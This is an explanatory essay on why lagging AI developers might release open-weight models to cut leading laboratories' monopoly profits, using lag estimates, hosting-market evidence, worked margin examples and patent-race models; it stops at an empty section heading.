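# Releasing open AI models to deny rivals monopoly profits

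## What does a lagging developer hope to deny its rivals?

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. Anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the files of their best models to themselves and charge for access. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba in China, Mistral in France and, for several years, Meta in the United States have put leading models online for anyone to download. Most of these firms trailed the best American laboratories when they did so.

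A developer that won't earn the profits of leadership may still be able to keep anyone else from earning them by releasing a nearly as good model for free. This is one of several possible reasons for a firm to give away an expensive product. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, a 2026 essay from the industry analyst firm RedMonk, quotes Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, as saying, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." About a year after he said this, Amazon released the weights of its own large model, Ergo.

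### What an open release hands over

Customers can use a closed model only through services that its developer runs or licenses. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, paying only for the computing. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), points out that users can also modify such a model. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies or set the price at which other companies rent out the model.

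A lagging developer can try to use its licence to keep other companies from selling access to its model. RedMonk notes that Moonshot released its large model Kimi K3 in July 2026 on tighter terms than the earlier K2. Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter version of its Qwen 3.8-Max under a standard open-source licence, but the licence for the 2.4-trillion-parameter version limits commercial use. A licence that kept other companies from selling access would protect the developer's own sales, but it would also remove much of the pressure on the leaders to cut prices. It is uncertain how firmly such terms bind, because the law has not settled whether copyright covers model weights.

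"Open source" is a stricter label than "open weight." Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases in its September 2026 review, and none came with the detailed information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

### Costs, margins and rents

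A developer pays for training once, before the first sale, and the bill is the same whether a thousand people use the model or a hundred million. It pays for inference, the running of the trained model to answer requests, again with every request. If F is the cost of training, c the cost of serving one unit of use, p the price of that unit and q the number of units sold, then

profit = (p − c) × q − F.

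A closed developer has to recover F from its margin, p − c. Suppose a hypothetical firm spends $3 billion on training and charges $5 per million tokens (the word fragments used to measure text), which cost it $2 to serve. It breaks even after selling 1,000 trillion tokens. If competition cuts the price by 40%, to $3, the margin falls from $3 to $1 and the firm must sell three times as many tokens, or 3,000 trillion, to break even.

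A hosting company that has downloaded an open-weight model did not pay F, so it can stay in business charging only slightly more than c. This is why a free model can lower prices.

Rent is profit above what it takes to keep a firm supplying a product, which the firm earns because rivals cannot match it. A high margin may include rent, but part of the margin recovers the cost of training, and part gives investors the return they need to keep their money in the firm. RedMonk describes the industry's turn from open to closed models in similar terms, as a way of creating a scarcity that vendors could then exploit. Rent denial means releasing a model in order to reduce a rival's rents. A release made for another purpose is not rent denial, even if it has the same effect on the rival's profits.

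The leader can lose more than its monopoly profits. Hosts that paid nothing for training can push prices so low that the leader can't recover its own training cost, which leaves it with less money for its next model. Whether the leader loses only its monopoly profits or also some of this funding may matter a good deal to the laggard and to everyone else.

### How far behind the open models are

The leader is the developer or state with the most capable models at a given time, and a laggard is one whose models are behind. The capability gap between them roughly limits the leader's monopoly profits, because the leader can charge a premium only while it sells something customers cannot get elsewhere. The gap can be measured in months or in test scores, and the two measures can give different results.

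In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in the industry, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on their measure, which combines many tests into one score. That is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate, still listed on its *Open-weight models* page, was around three months. In a September 2026 review, Mozilla estimated the lag at 4.4 months using different data, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. However, Mozilla campaigns for open models, and Tom's Hardware quotes its technology chief as calling the review partly advocacy.

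The newest figures come from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published on 3 December. For each open model, he counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high to when the open model's weights became public. By this method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95 and Amazon's Ergo 175. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model at the time of writing, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had appeared. The lag grows each day until one does, so a figure from launch day shows it at its lowest. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, but this matters less for rents because nobody can buy a private model.

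Open models have mostly done worse on hacking tasks. UK AISI tested models on 70 short exercises in skills such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as closed models four months older on the exercises, and about as well as one nearly seven months older on the network. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months that the institute measured through most of 2025. The institute cautioned that the result could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026.

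Later evidence seems to support that caution. In joint tests by UK AISI and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), Kimi K3 got to step 17 of the simulated attack on average, while the best American models got to step 28.5. On a set of 41 flaws in browser software, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best models achieved for 20 of the flaws on average. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's hacking index to place GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Barry's tests differ from the British ones, so the two figures do not show a trend.

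The measured lag depends on the test, even for a single model. In April 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier across its whole suite of tests. On UK AISI's short exercises, the same model matched a closed model only five months older. So although "about four months" is a fair summary of the lag in general ability for most of 2026, it is a poor guide to the lag in any particular use.

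There are also signs of a wider gap at the end of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the Chinese models' lag could grow to nine months, because the United States has tightened access to chips and American firms have made distillation (training one model on another's outputs) harder. That is a news outlet's projection, but the scores it reports are more solid. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, against 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka found the same Kimi model only three months behind, but he used another of the firm's indices, built for comparisons over time, which explains some of the difference. The gap in points also widens as soon as the leader improves, while the lag in months is counted from the date when closed models passed the laggard's present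 score, so it grows only one day at a time.

Both numbers affect a leader's rents. The lag in months roughly measures how long the leader can sell a given level of ability without a free equivalent. The gap in points measures how much better its newest product is today, which affects the premium that customers will pay. Some customers will pay no premium. RedMonk argues that many tasks need only a model that is good enough, and it reckons that open models had already reached the level that made closed ones so useful to programmers in late 2025.

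The best open models require a lot of hardware to run. Kimi K3 needs about 1.5 terabytes of memory. In a Mozilla comparison reported by Tom's Hardware, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. The leader therefore competes mostly with companies that host open models at scale, and less with customers who run them on a machine in the office.

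### Two opposed predictions

If a release does cut the leader's rents, that could either intensify or ease racing among AI developers (spending more, releasing sooner or taking less care to stay or get ahead). There is a plausible argument for each outcome.

On the first view, lower monopoly profits slow the race, because developers have less to gain from winning and less money to compete with, since profits and the expectation of profits pay for the next round of training. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) describe a fear that had spread through the industry by August. If open models stay close enough to the frontier at a fraction of the cost, models become a commodity, which would be "disastrous for frontier lab margins", though they think the outlook for the leaders is better than that. Outside investment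 does not remove the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic depend partly on investors who value them at enormous sums, and RedMonk observes that to justify those valuations, the companies would have to keep growing at profitable prices while cheaper models compete for the same customers.

On the second line of reasoning, an open release speeds up the race. Once customers can get an equally good model for free, the leader can no longer rely on its current model for income and must soon offer a better one.

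The disagreement depends on what counts as the prize in a race. The prize is the difference in value to a competitor between winning, or staying ahead, and not doing so, and it can grow while profits fall. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a leader would earn $10 billion a year with a new model and $6 billion if it kept selling only the old one. The prize for releasing the new model is $4 billion. If a laggard then releases a free model as good as the old one, the leader might earn only $1 billion with the old model and $7 billion with the new one. The leader earns less either way, but the prize has risen to $6 billion. If the next free model follows so quickly that the new one earns only $3 billion, the prize falls to $2 billion and the first prediction seems right. The answer therefore depends on how fast the laggards follow, and also on whether a leader with lower profits can still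 fund the new model, which this example ignores. Formal models of races give the problem a more careful treatment.

The history fits the second prediction but doesn't confirm it. Cloutier and colleagues divide the years since 2022 into three eras and find that in each, a closed laboratory jumped ahead, then others worked out how it did so and closed the gap, with each catch-up taking about half as long as the one before. But three eras are a small sample for a trend, and the leaders might have jumped just as early with no open models behind them, since they were also racing one another.

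### Intent, harm and reaction

Three claims about open models each need their own kind of evidence: that the models hurt the leading developers, that lagging developers intended this harm, and that the leaders sped up as a result. Prices, margins and revenue can show whether the harm occurred. Evidence of a laggard's intent includes what its executives said and whether the release would have made sense without any rival to hurt. Nvidia, for example, publishes open models and sells the chips that run them, so it has reason to want free models everywhere, whatever their effect on OpenAI. A leader's reaction shows in its release dates, its spending and its dealings with government.

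DeepSeek's first great success shows that an open release can frighten investors without necessarily reducing rivals' profits. The company released the weights of a strong model in late December 2024, and its reasoning model R1 followed in January. Thirty-three days after the December release, according to RedMonk, Nvidia temporarily lost more than half a trillion dollars in market value. That loss fell on the shareholders of a chip maker, which does not depend on selling access to closed models. Cloutier and colleagues maintain that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That may be too sweeping, but if it is even roughly right, the most famous open release caused a panic without taking much rent from anyone. The panic is also no evidence of what DeepSeek wanted.

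Mistakes are possible in the other direction too. A laggard may try to hurt a leader and fail because its model is too weak. A leader may hurry because it fears a loss that never comes. A leader that launches a new model a month after a rival's free release may have been responding to another closed laboratory instead.

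## How does a free model lower what a rival can charge?

A free release puts pressure on the leader's prices mostly through hosting companies, which sell access to the model online and compete with one another for customers.

### From published weights to a price ceiling

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models and hosts. The number of hosts that had appeared there rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, mainly because new hosts joined to serve open models. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found 16 companies offering DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Extra sellers lower the price of a model only if they are free to undercut one another. Five services sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet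 4, but all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it.

Companies that host an open model usually have no training costs to recover, so competition between them can push its price down towards the cost of renting the chips. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, notes that this cost, rather than any single vendor, limited the price of R1. Many releases never attract this much competition. In late 2025, 137 of the open models that Demirer and colleagues tracked had a single host, and only 14 had ten or more.

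Even hosts of the same model are not perfect substitutes. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen et al., 2026) tested six open models and found that some hosts charged up to 8.8 times as much as others for the same model. The more expensive hosts were faster but no more accurate. In 5 of 18 combinations of model and task, the cheapest host scored more than five percentage points below the best. The leader therefore has to compete with the lowest price from a host that runs the model properly.

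Call that price h, and let v be what the leader's extra quality and convenience are worth to a particular buyer, both per million tokens. The buyer will stay with the leader only if

leader's price ≤ h + v.

The sum on the right is the most the leader can charge. This limit also applies to buyers who never use the open model, because they could switch to it. Dubach (2026), in *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, adds that the limit holds even if most users never run a model themselves.

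### A worked example

Suppose a leader charges $15 per million tokens and spends $2 serving them, for a margin of $13. Hosts then offer a free model at $1.20. On routine work, such as summarising documents, the leader's model is worth $3 more to the buyer, so its ceiling is $4.20 and its margin falls to $2.20. On hard tasks the free model fails, and the margin stays at $13. If 70% of the work is routine, the average margin is

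0.7 × $2.20 + 0.3 × $13 = $5.44,

a fall of 58%. The result depends heavily on how much of the work is routine and on how large the quality premium is:

| Quality premium on routine work | 30% routine | 70% routine | 90% routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $9.16 (down 30%) | $4.04 (down 69%) | $1.48 (down 89%) |
| $3 | $9.76 (down 25%) | $5.44 (down 58%) | $3.28 (down 75%) |
| $8 | $11.26 (down 13%) | $8.94 (down 31%) | $7.78 (down 40%) |

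A free model that can do only a few kinds of work does limited damage, even if it does them almost as well as the leader's model. If the premium drops below 80 cents, the leader can't cover its serving cost on routine work and would do better to give that work up.

This arithmetic depends on the leader being able to charge different prices for routine and hard work. Laboratories can roughly do this by selling families of models, such as Anthropic's, which runs from the small Haiku to the large Fable. If the leader had to set one price, it could charge $4.20, keep all its customers and earn $2.20 per million tokens. At $15 it would lose the routine work but still earn $13 per million tokens on the other 30%, or $3.90 averaged over its original volume. Keeping the price at $15 is the better option until routine work exceeds about 83% of the total.

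So a leader can lose a lot of profit without changing its list price. Demirer and colleagues found that most closed models keep their launch price for as long as they are on sale, although *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that closed rivals cut prices after each major open release. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, found that people use closed models for high-value tasks and open models for large volumes of lower-value ones, as the single-price case predicts.

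The example also holds usage fixed, but lower prices should increase it. In Demirer and colleagues' preliminary estimates, a host that cuts its price for a model by 1% sells slightly more than 1% more of it. If total demand rose in proportion to the price cut, a cut from $15 to $4.20 would multiply routine usage by about 3.6, and the leader's profit on that work would fall by 40% instead of 83%. Total demand probably rises less than that, because some of a host's extra sales come from customers switching from other hosts.

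### Why many buyers stay

For a long time, most buyers did not choose the cheaper open models. Nagle and Yue found that closed models handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, at an average price of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models. The open models scored about 90% as well on a test of graduate-level science. Even after adjusting for price and test scores, open models got 63% to 88% less use than comparable closed ones. Buyers were evidently paying for something other than test performance, but Nagle and Yue could not identify it from the data.

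Switching costs are probably one reason customers stay with closed models. In Eastwood's interview *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, Nagle says that companies build a whole ecosystem around a closed model, and that leaving it is expensive in the short run even if it saves money later. This expense raises the ceiling on the leader's price. If a customer in the worked example must spend $200,000 to switch and expects to use 100 billion tokens afterwards, switching adds $2 per million tokens and raises the ceiling from $4.20 to $6.20. For a customer using ten times as much, it adds only 20 cents, so large users have the most reason to leave. Taboga cites a startup, Lindy, that reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

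Switching costs seem to delay customers' move to free models more than prevent it. By Taboga's estimates, the share of OpenRouter's tokens handled by the four leading American laboratories' closed models fell from 62% in January 2026 to 23% in July, although their total usage kept growing. But OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the market and attracts customers who want to switch easily, so companies elsewhere are probably slower to switch.

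Leaders also sell more than access to a model. Taboga stresses that a product such as Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, includes software that calls the model repeatedly, connections to other programs and promises about reliability. Model weights include none of this, so a free model replaces only one part of the product. But customers can sometimes replace that part and keep using the rest. Outlook Business, a business magazine, reports that DeepSeek's documentation explains how to use its models inside Claude Code.

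Banks, hospitals and public bodies often need a supplier they can hold liable, and a downloaded model doesn't come with one. Chinese models also raise the worry that Chinese law obliges companies to cooperate with state intelligence. A trusted host can remove some of these objections. In September 2026, Amazon began offering Kimi K3 on its cloud platform under the same security controls as closed models. This addresses concerns about who handles customers' data, but not concerns about how the model itself behaves.

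The laggard's own licence can also weaken the effect. Moonshot AI asked large commercial users of Kimi K2 only to display the model's name (Willison, 2026). For K3, it requires a separate agreement with any model-hosting business that, together with its affiliates, has revenue of more than $20 million over 12 months. The technology blog Interconnected calls that threshold comically low because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

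Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists eleven hosts for K3, but they have hardly competed on price. Several of the hosts on the comparison site CloudPrice charge exactly what Moonshot does, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. By contrast, the cheapest of the 22 hosts for the earlier Kimi K2.6 in Token Monopoly's *Best value Kimi K2.6 API providers* undercuts Moonshot by more than a fifth. Hardware costs don't explain the K3 price. SemiAnalysis' *Cheapest GPU for Kimi K3* puts them as low as 8 cents per million tokens on the most efficient machines, while even the discounted rate for repeated input is 30 cents. Fees owed to Moonshot or a shortage of suitable machines could account for the difference. Either would let the leader charge more than it could against a freely hosted model.

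Running a very large model in-house rarely costs less than paying a host to run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for K3. Renting 64 chips at a hypothetical $3 each per hour would cost about $138,000 a month, whether or not they were in use. The same money would buy about 115 billion tokens from a host at the worked example's price of $1.20 per million, so only a very heavy user would save money by running such a model itself.

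A low price per token can also be misleading if the model needs many tokens to finish a job. In Artificial Analysis's tests, K3 produced about 130 million output tokens, roughly twice the median for other models. Outlook Business reports that this brought its cost per task to about $2, almost exactly the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, even though K3's list price is 25% lower. If the free model in the worked example used twice as many tokens as the leader's, its real price would be $2.40 and the leader's ceiling would rise to $5.40.

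### How long the pressure lasts

Published weights stay available, so they permanently limit what anyone can charge for that level of ability. But the limit matters less once customers want something better. None of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 existed that February. By November 2026, about four months after K3's release, Artificial Analysis had marked it as deprecated because Moonshot had replaced it with K3.1 Pro.

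Suppose the leader in the example launches a better model every eight months, and a free equivalent arrives four months after each launch. Until then, no free model can substitute for the leader's. The leader earns $13 per million tokens for half the time and $5.44 for the other half, an average of $9.22. That is a fall of 29%, half what the single release seemed to achieve. If the free model arrives after two months instead, the average is $7.33. If the laggard stops releasing models, the leader's margin returns to $13 with its next launch.

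To hold down the leader's prices, open developers must therefore keep paying to train new models, and the leader has a reason to launch its next model sooner. Nagle and Yue found that open developers are catching up faster, taking an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed model on the science test in the first half of 2024 and 13 weeks a year later.

The leader's recovery would be weaker in work that doesn't need increasingly capable models. In late 2025, according to Demirer and colleagues, programmers on OpenRouter used models with an average score of 0.51 on a general index of ability, while people translating text used models averaging 0.32. An old free model can hold down the price of translation long after most programmers have stopped using it.

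### Cheap complements and poorer rivals

A company may want another firm's product to be cheap without wishing to harm that firm. The best-known statement of this idea is *Strategy Letter V* (2002), an essay by the software entrepreneur Joel Spolsky on his blog, Joel on Software. A complement is a product that people usually buy together with another, as they do flights and hotel rooms. When flights to Miami get cheaper, hotels there can fill more rooms or charge more. Spolsky concluded that "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements", meaning that they try to create enough competition in the complement to push its price as low as it can sustainably go.

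For a company that rents out computers, AI models are a complement. Suppose a customer will pay up to $20 for a job that needs both a model and rented computing. If the model costs $15, the computing company can charge at most $5. If a free release brings the model's price down to $4.20, the company can charge up to $15.80, or charge less and win customers who used to find the job too expensive.

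Spolsky warned that the strategy works poorly when products are not interchangeable. Even when a program is free, people must spend time learning it and converting their work, and he thought one tiny difference was enough to keep a program from being a true commodity. On this reasoning, companies hosting the same open model should compete with each other on price much more fiercely than that model competes with the leader's, so the premium v matters a great deal.

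When a company makes its complement cheap, a rival may lose money, but the company doesn't profit from that loss. Wanting a cheaper complement is therefore a different motive from rent denial. Suppose the leader found a cheaper way to run its model and passed the whole saving on to customers. The computing company would gain from the lower price, but a laggard interested only in rent denial would get nothing, because the leader's margin would be unchanged. A tax that took most of the leader's profits without changing its prices would give the laggard what it wanted but wouldn't help the computing company.

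Spolsky also describes a defensive motive that combines the two. A company may support a free product to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly in it, because the rival could then raise the price of something else that customers need. The company wants to limit its rival's power in order to protect its own sales.

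## When does it pay to give a model away from behind?

A laggard that has finished training a model can sell access to it for licence revenue or give it away. Giving it away brings more users, some of whom will improve the model or build products around it. A release may also leave the leader with less money, which can benefit the laggard later.

### What the laggard gives up and gains

Let L be the licence revenue that the laggard gives up, and A the value to it of wider adoption and outside improvements. Let D be the extra profit it would make in some later contest because the leader had become weaker, and m the chance that this contest takes place. Releasing the model pays if

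A + m × D > L.

The cost of training does not appear because the laggard has already paid it.

Suppose the laggard could earn $300 million by selling licences, or gain $180 million from wider adoption by giving the model away. On these figures alone, it should keep the model closed. But if a weakened leader would be worth $250 million to it later, and there is an 80% chance that they will compete again, releasing the model brings an expected $200 million more. Release then comes out $80 million ahead. If the chance of competing again is below 48%, the laggard should sell licences.

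D is usually much smaller than the leader's loss. If the release costs the leader $2 billion, most of that money goes to customers through lower prices. A company that cares only about its own profits gains from the leader's loss only if the two compete again. They might compete in the next generation of models, when the leader has less to spend on training, or in another market, such as cloud computing or search, where the leader could otherwise have spent its AI profits. If a laggard is about to leave the business and has no other market to defend, m is zero and the leader's loss is worth nothing to it.

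A developer that gives away a model far behind the leader's loses little revenue, because few customers would have paid for it, but also does the leader little harm. Both the harm and the lost revenue grow as the model gets closer to the leader's, so being further behind doesn't steadily strengthen the case for a release.

### Publishing to spoil a rival's patent

Legal scholars and economists have studied a similar choice in patent races. The law allows patents only on inventions that are new and not obvious given what is already public. *Publish or Perish* (Parchomovsky, 2000) showed how a firm that is losing the race can exploit this rule. If a rival has designed a computer chip 10% faster than any other, the firm can publish its own design for a chip that is 5% faster. That design may be too small an advance to patent, but publishing it may make the rival's chip look like too small an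 advance as well. Publishing also takes less work than patenting, because under the American rules of the time a firm needed a working invention to win a patent, but theoretical results could be enough to block one.

Parchomovsky modeled this as a dice game. Two drug companies each pay $1 to roll a die that shows 1 or 4 with equal probability, and each can pay another $1 for a second roll. Points represent progress beyond the prior art, and a patent requires at least 6, so a company needs two 4s. The company with the patent earns $20 and the other earns nothing. If one company has 8 points and the other has 5, the second publishes its results, which leaves its rival only 3 points above the prior art. Neither then gets a patent, and they share the market and earn $8 each. A company with 2 points can't block the patent by publishing, because its rival would still be 6 points above the prior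 art.

The option to publish gives a company that is behind a reason to stay in the race. A company that rolls a 1 can no longer win a patent, and without this option it would quit. But if its rival has rolled a 4, there is a one in four chance that both will roll a 4 next, and the company that is behind could then publish and earn $8. The second roll is therefore worth $2 on average and costs $1. Average research spending by the two companies rises from $3.00 to $3.50, and each company's expected profit falls from $2.875 to $2.125.

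Parchomovsky also gave one company a better die, which shows a 4 two-thirds of the time. In that version, the option to publish cuts the stronger company's expected profit by almost a third, from $6.11 to $4.16. It raises the weaker company's by about 5%, from $2.39 to $2.50.

That 5% gain depends on only two companies sharing the market after publication. But Parchomovsky acknowledges that anyone can use published results and that the real payoff may be much lower than $8. If each company's share fell below about $7.67, the weaker company would be worse off than if nobody could publish. In the race with equal dice, a share below $4 would not justify paying for the second roll. An open AI release likewise allows every company that can host the model to enter the market.

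Bar (2006), in *Defensive Publications in an R&D Race*, modelled a race with many stages and found that publication makes it longer. The dice game can't show this because it always ends after two rolls. Firms in Bar's model publish when they are behind and their rival is close to winning. Suppose a patent requires ten steps beyond the prior art, and the leader has taken nine and the follower six. If the follower publishes its six steps, the leader has seven left instead of one, and the follower has ten left instead of four. The follower is still three steps behind, but it has gained time to catch up. Bar found that firms are more likely to publish if they are patient or have a higher chance of success in their research. When firms also choose how much to invest, publishing partly replaces research spending, whereas in Parchomovsky's game it increases spending.

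Leaders can use disclosure as well. Lichtman, Baker and Kraus (2000), in *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System*, showed that a leader may disclose results to lower a rival's expected payoff and so encourage the rival to quit. They also considered a private bargain in which the laggard keeps quiet in return for a favourable licence. An AI leader might similarly offer a laggard cheap access to its technology if the laggard keeps its model closed. But the leader would need a deal with every laggard that could release a comparable model, and these deals could raise antitrust problems.

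Companies do publish defensively. Henkel and Pangerl (2008) conducted 56 interviews, including with most of the industrial firms in Germany's main stock index, and found that 70% of the companies used the tactic, for up to a third of their inventions. Some may have published only so that nobody could stop them from using their own work. A law that Congress passed in 2011 offers better evidence about laggards. It gave priority to the first inventor to file for a patent instead of the first to invent. Parchomovsky had argued that such a change would favour firms that publish, by giving them longer to block a patent. *Strategic Scientific Disclosure* (Valentine, Zhang and Zheng, 2025) found that after the reform, firms published more science in areas where their own patenting lagged.

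### Where the comparison with patents breaks down

AI leaders earn their rents mainly by keeping their models secret and better than anyone else's. Publishing a design can stop a rival from patenting a better one, but releasing a weaker open model doesn't stop the leader from charging extra for its better model. The leader can also win back lost margin with its next model.

A laggard in AI also gives up more by publishing. In the dice game, the patent keeps the company that loses the race out of the market, so that company has no revenue to lose by publishing. An AI leader usually has no patent to stop a laggard from selling its own model, so a laggard that releases its weights gives up revenue. The laggard also has to train a model that works, whereas a drug company can block a patent by publishing unfinished research.

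The need for a later contest does carry over to AI. The company that publishes in the dice game profits only because it can then sell the drug itself. Parchomovsky adds that a rival that has spent heavily on a spoiled race may be less able to pay for other research, which is one way D could be positive. Bar's result about patience should carry over too, since the laggard gives up money now for a benefit later. Bar's result about timing is harder to apply because AI development has no agreed finishing line, so it is unclear when a leader is "close to winning".

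### Harm to rivals in models of AI openness

Economists who have modelled the decision to open an AI model mostly explain it by the lost revenue (L) and the outside help (A). *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) describes a technology company that owns some of the applications that use AI and has a model at least as good as the best free one. The company can license the model to other software makers, or open it permanently and let outsiders help improve it. It opens the model only if its lead over the best free model is below some threshold, because a small lead brings in little licence revenue. Medium-sized companies are the most willing to open their models, because small ones have too few applications to benefit much from faster improvement and very large ones can improve their models without help.

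Habibi's data are consistent with a threshold. Among 86 models, each additional 10 points of lead over the best open model on a 100-point general-knowledge test was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance of release. There is also some evidence that releasing a model attracts outside help. After Meta released its first LLaMA model to researchers in February 2023, language-model researchers became 40% to 140% more active on the code-sharing site GitHub, compared with programmers on projects outside AI. The whole field was growing quickly at the time, so Habibi does not attribute all of this increase to LLaMA. More research by outsiders also does not necessarily give Meta a better model.

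Habibi's company has only the free model as a rival, so a closed leader's losses don't enter its payoff. But the company sometimes sacrifices money to weaken the free model. If it plans to keep its own model closed, it charges less than the price that would maximise its current revenue, to keep customers from moving to the free model and helping to improve it. It accepts the loss because it will face the free model again in the next period, which is the same reasoning as in the term m × D.

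Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, tried to estimate the value of outside help by studying 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team. They assume that each owner decides how open to be by weighing wider adoption now and better models later against the cost of exposing its work to imitators. The immediate benefits came to less than half of that cost, and only Qwen had a statistically clear short-run gain. They attribute the rest of the benefit to improvements in future models, and estimate that 100 more outside developers are associated with an increase of about 0.05 in the next model's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1.

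The study infers this long-run value from the owners' choice to be open. It accounts for closed models by letting outside developers choose them and by letting an owner's cost of being open depend on how far its model trails the best one. But it includes no separate benefit to owners from harming closed rivals. If Meta had released a model partly to hurt OpenAI, the method could have counted that motive as hope for a better model later. The estimates also imply that openness attracts fewer extra users as models improve, and none above a quality score of about 0.43. The best model in the data scored 0.575. Jamison and Yu suggest that strong models need too much computing power for many users to run them. If so, A may be smallest for the trailing owners that can harm the leader most.

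*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a market in which openness helps the rival. An established developer chooses its fee and its degree of openness before a competitor arrives. Greater openness, which includes documentation and tools as well as weights, makes it cheaper for a customer to adapt the developer's model to its own product. It also makes the competitor's model cheaper to adapt later, because the customer can reuse some of the public material. The customer stays with the first developer only if its experience with that developer's model saves it at least as much as the public material would save it on the competitor's.

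The developer's best strategy depends on how valuable that experience is. If it is worth little, the developer opens its model fully, charges a high fee and lets the customer leave. If it is worth more, the developer restricts openness to keep the customer. If it is worth a great deal, the developer can cut its fee and open up again, though not fully, because heavier use will tie the customer to its model. The developer cares about the competitor's loss only when that loss means keeping the customer. Xu and colleagues also assume that the two models are about equally capable, so neither developer is a laggard in the usual sense.

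*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) includes no rival developers. Its developer earns a share of the revenue of a company that adapts its AI model, and weighs this against reputation, running costs and regulatory penalties. The developer generally prefers to keep its model closed if the model is already good.

In these four models, developers have plausible reasons to open an AI model without wanting to hurt anyone. But the four are not evidence against rent denial, because none of them includes a separate gain for the developer from a closed leader's losses.

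### Why laggards may wait for one another

The laggard in the first example had already trained its model. Suppose the next one will cost $340 million to train. If the laggard sells access for $300 million, it will lose $40 million. If it releases the model, it will gain $180 million from adoption and $200 million from a weaker leader, for a net gain of $40 million. The model is therefore worth training only if releasing it weakens the leader.

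Now suppose a second laggard could train an equally good model. Only the best free model limits the leader's price, so a second one of the same quality would not reduce the leader's profits further. If the second laggard pays for a release, the first gets its $200 million benefit without spending anything. Training its own model would then cost the first laggard $340 million and bring in at most another $180 million.

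A slightly better model changes this only a little. Suppose the first release raises the best free model's score from 40 to 50 and costs the leader $2 billion. If the harm is proportional to the improvement, a later release that scores 52 costs the leader another $400 million, but the extra two points would be worth only $40 million to the laggard that paid for them. A later release that scores 49 costs the leader nothing.

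Each laggard would therefore like another to go first, and the result may be that nobody does. Suppose that n identical laggards decide independently and that each trains a model with probability p. Training is worth $40 million to a laggard whatever the others do, if the adoption benefit does not shrink when several release. Waiting is worth $200 million if at least one of the others releases, and nothing if none does. With two or more laggards, the two choices are equally good when

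200 × (1 − (1 − p)^(n − 1)) = 40.

| Number of laggards | Chance that each trains | Chance of at least one release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 36% |
| 3 | 11% | 28% |
| 5 | 5% | 24% |

Adding laggards makes a release less likely, even though three of them would together gain $600 million from a weaker leader. Real companies watch and respond to one another, so the percentages are only illustrative. One laggard may also have much more at stake than the others and pay for the model while they wait. A government or investor that cared about the profits of all three could count the full $600 million and fund the model itself.

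Habibi reaches a related result in a different way. In that analysis, the expected value of developing a new AI model generally falls as the best free one improves, until only larger companies find it worthwhile. But this is partly because Habibi assumes that development costs rise with the quality of the existing free model.

Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all kept releasing models, often within months of one another. It is hard to see why all three would keep paying to do this only to weaken the leaders. They probably also gain something that a competitor's release would not give them, such as users of their own. In the example, a laggard would train its model regardless of what the others did if adoption alone were worth more than $340 million. Competition for users may also discourage laggards from waiting. Habibi points out that opening a model worse than the best free one would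 not change outside users' choices, so a laggard that wants those users has a reason to release something better than the other laggards' models.

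## How can rent denial be told apart from other reasons to release a model?

A developer can have good reasons to publish a model's weights besides denying its rivals profits. Each reason would lead it to release a somewhat different model, or to set different terms, so the release gives some evidence of the motive.

### Other reasons to release a model

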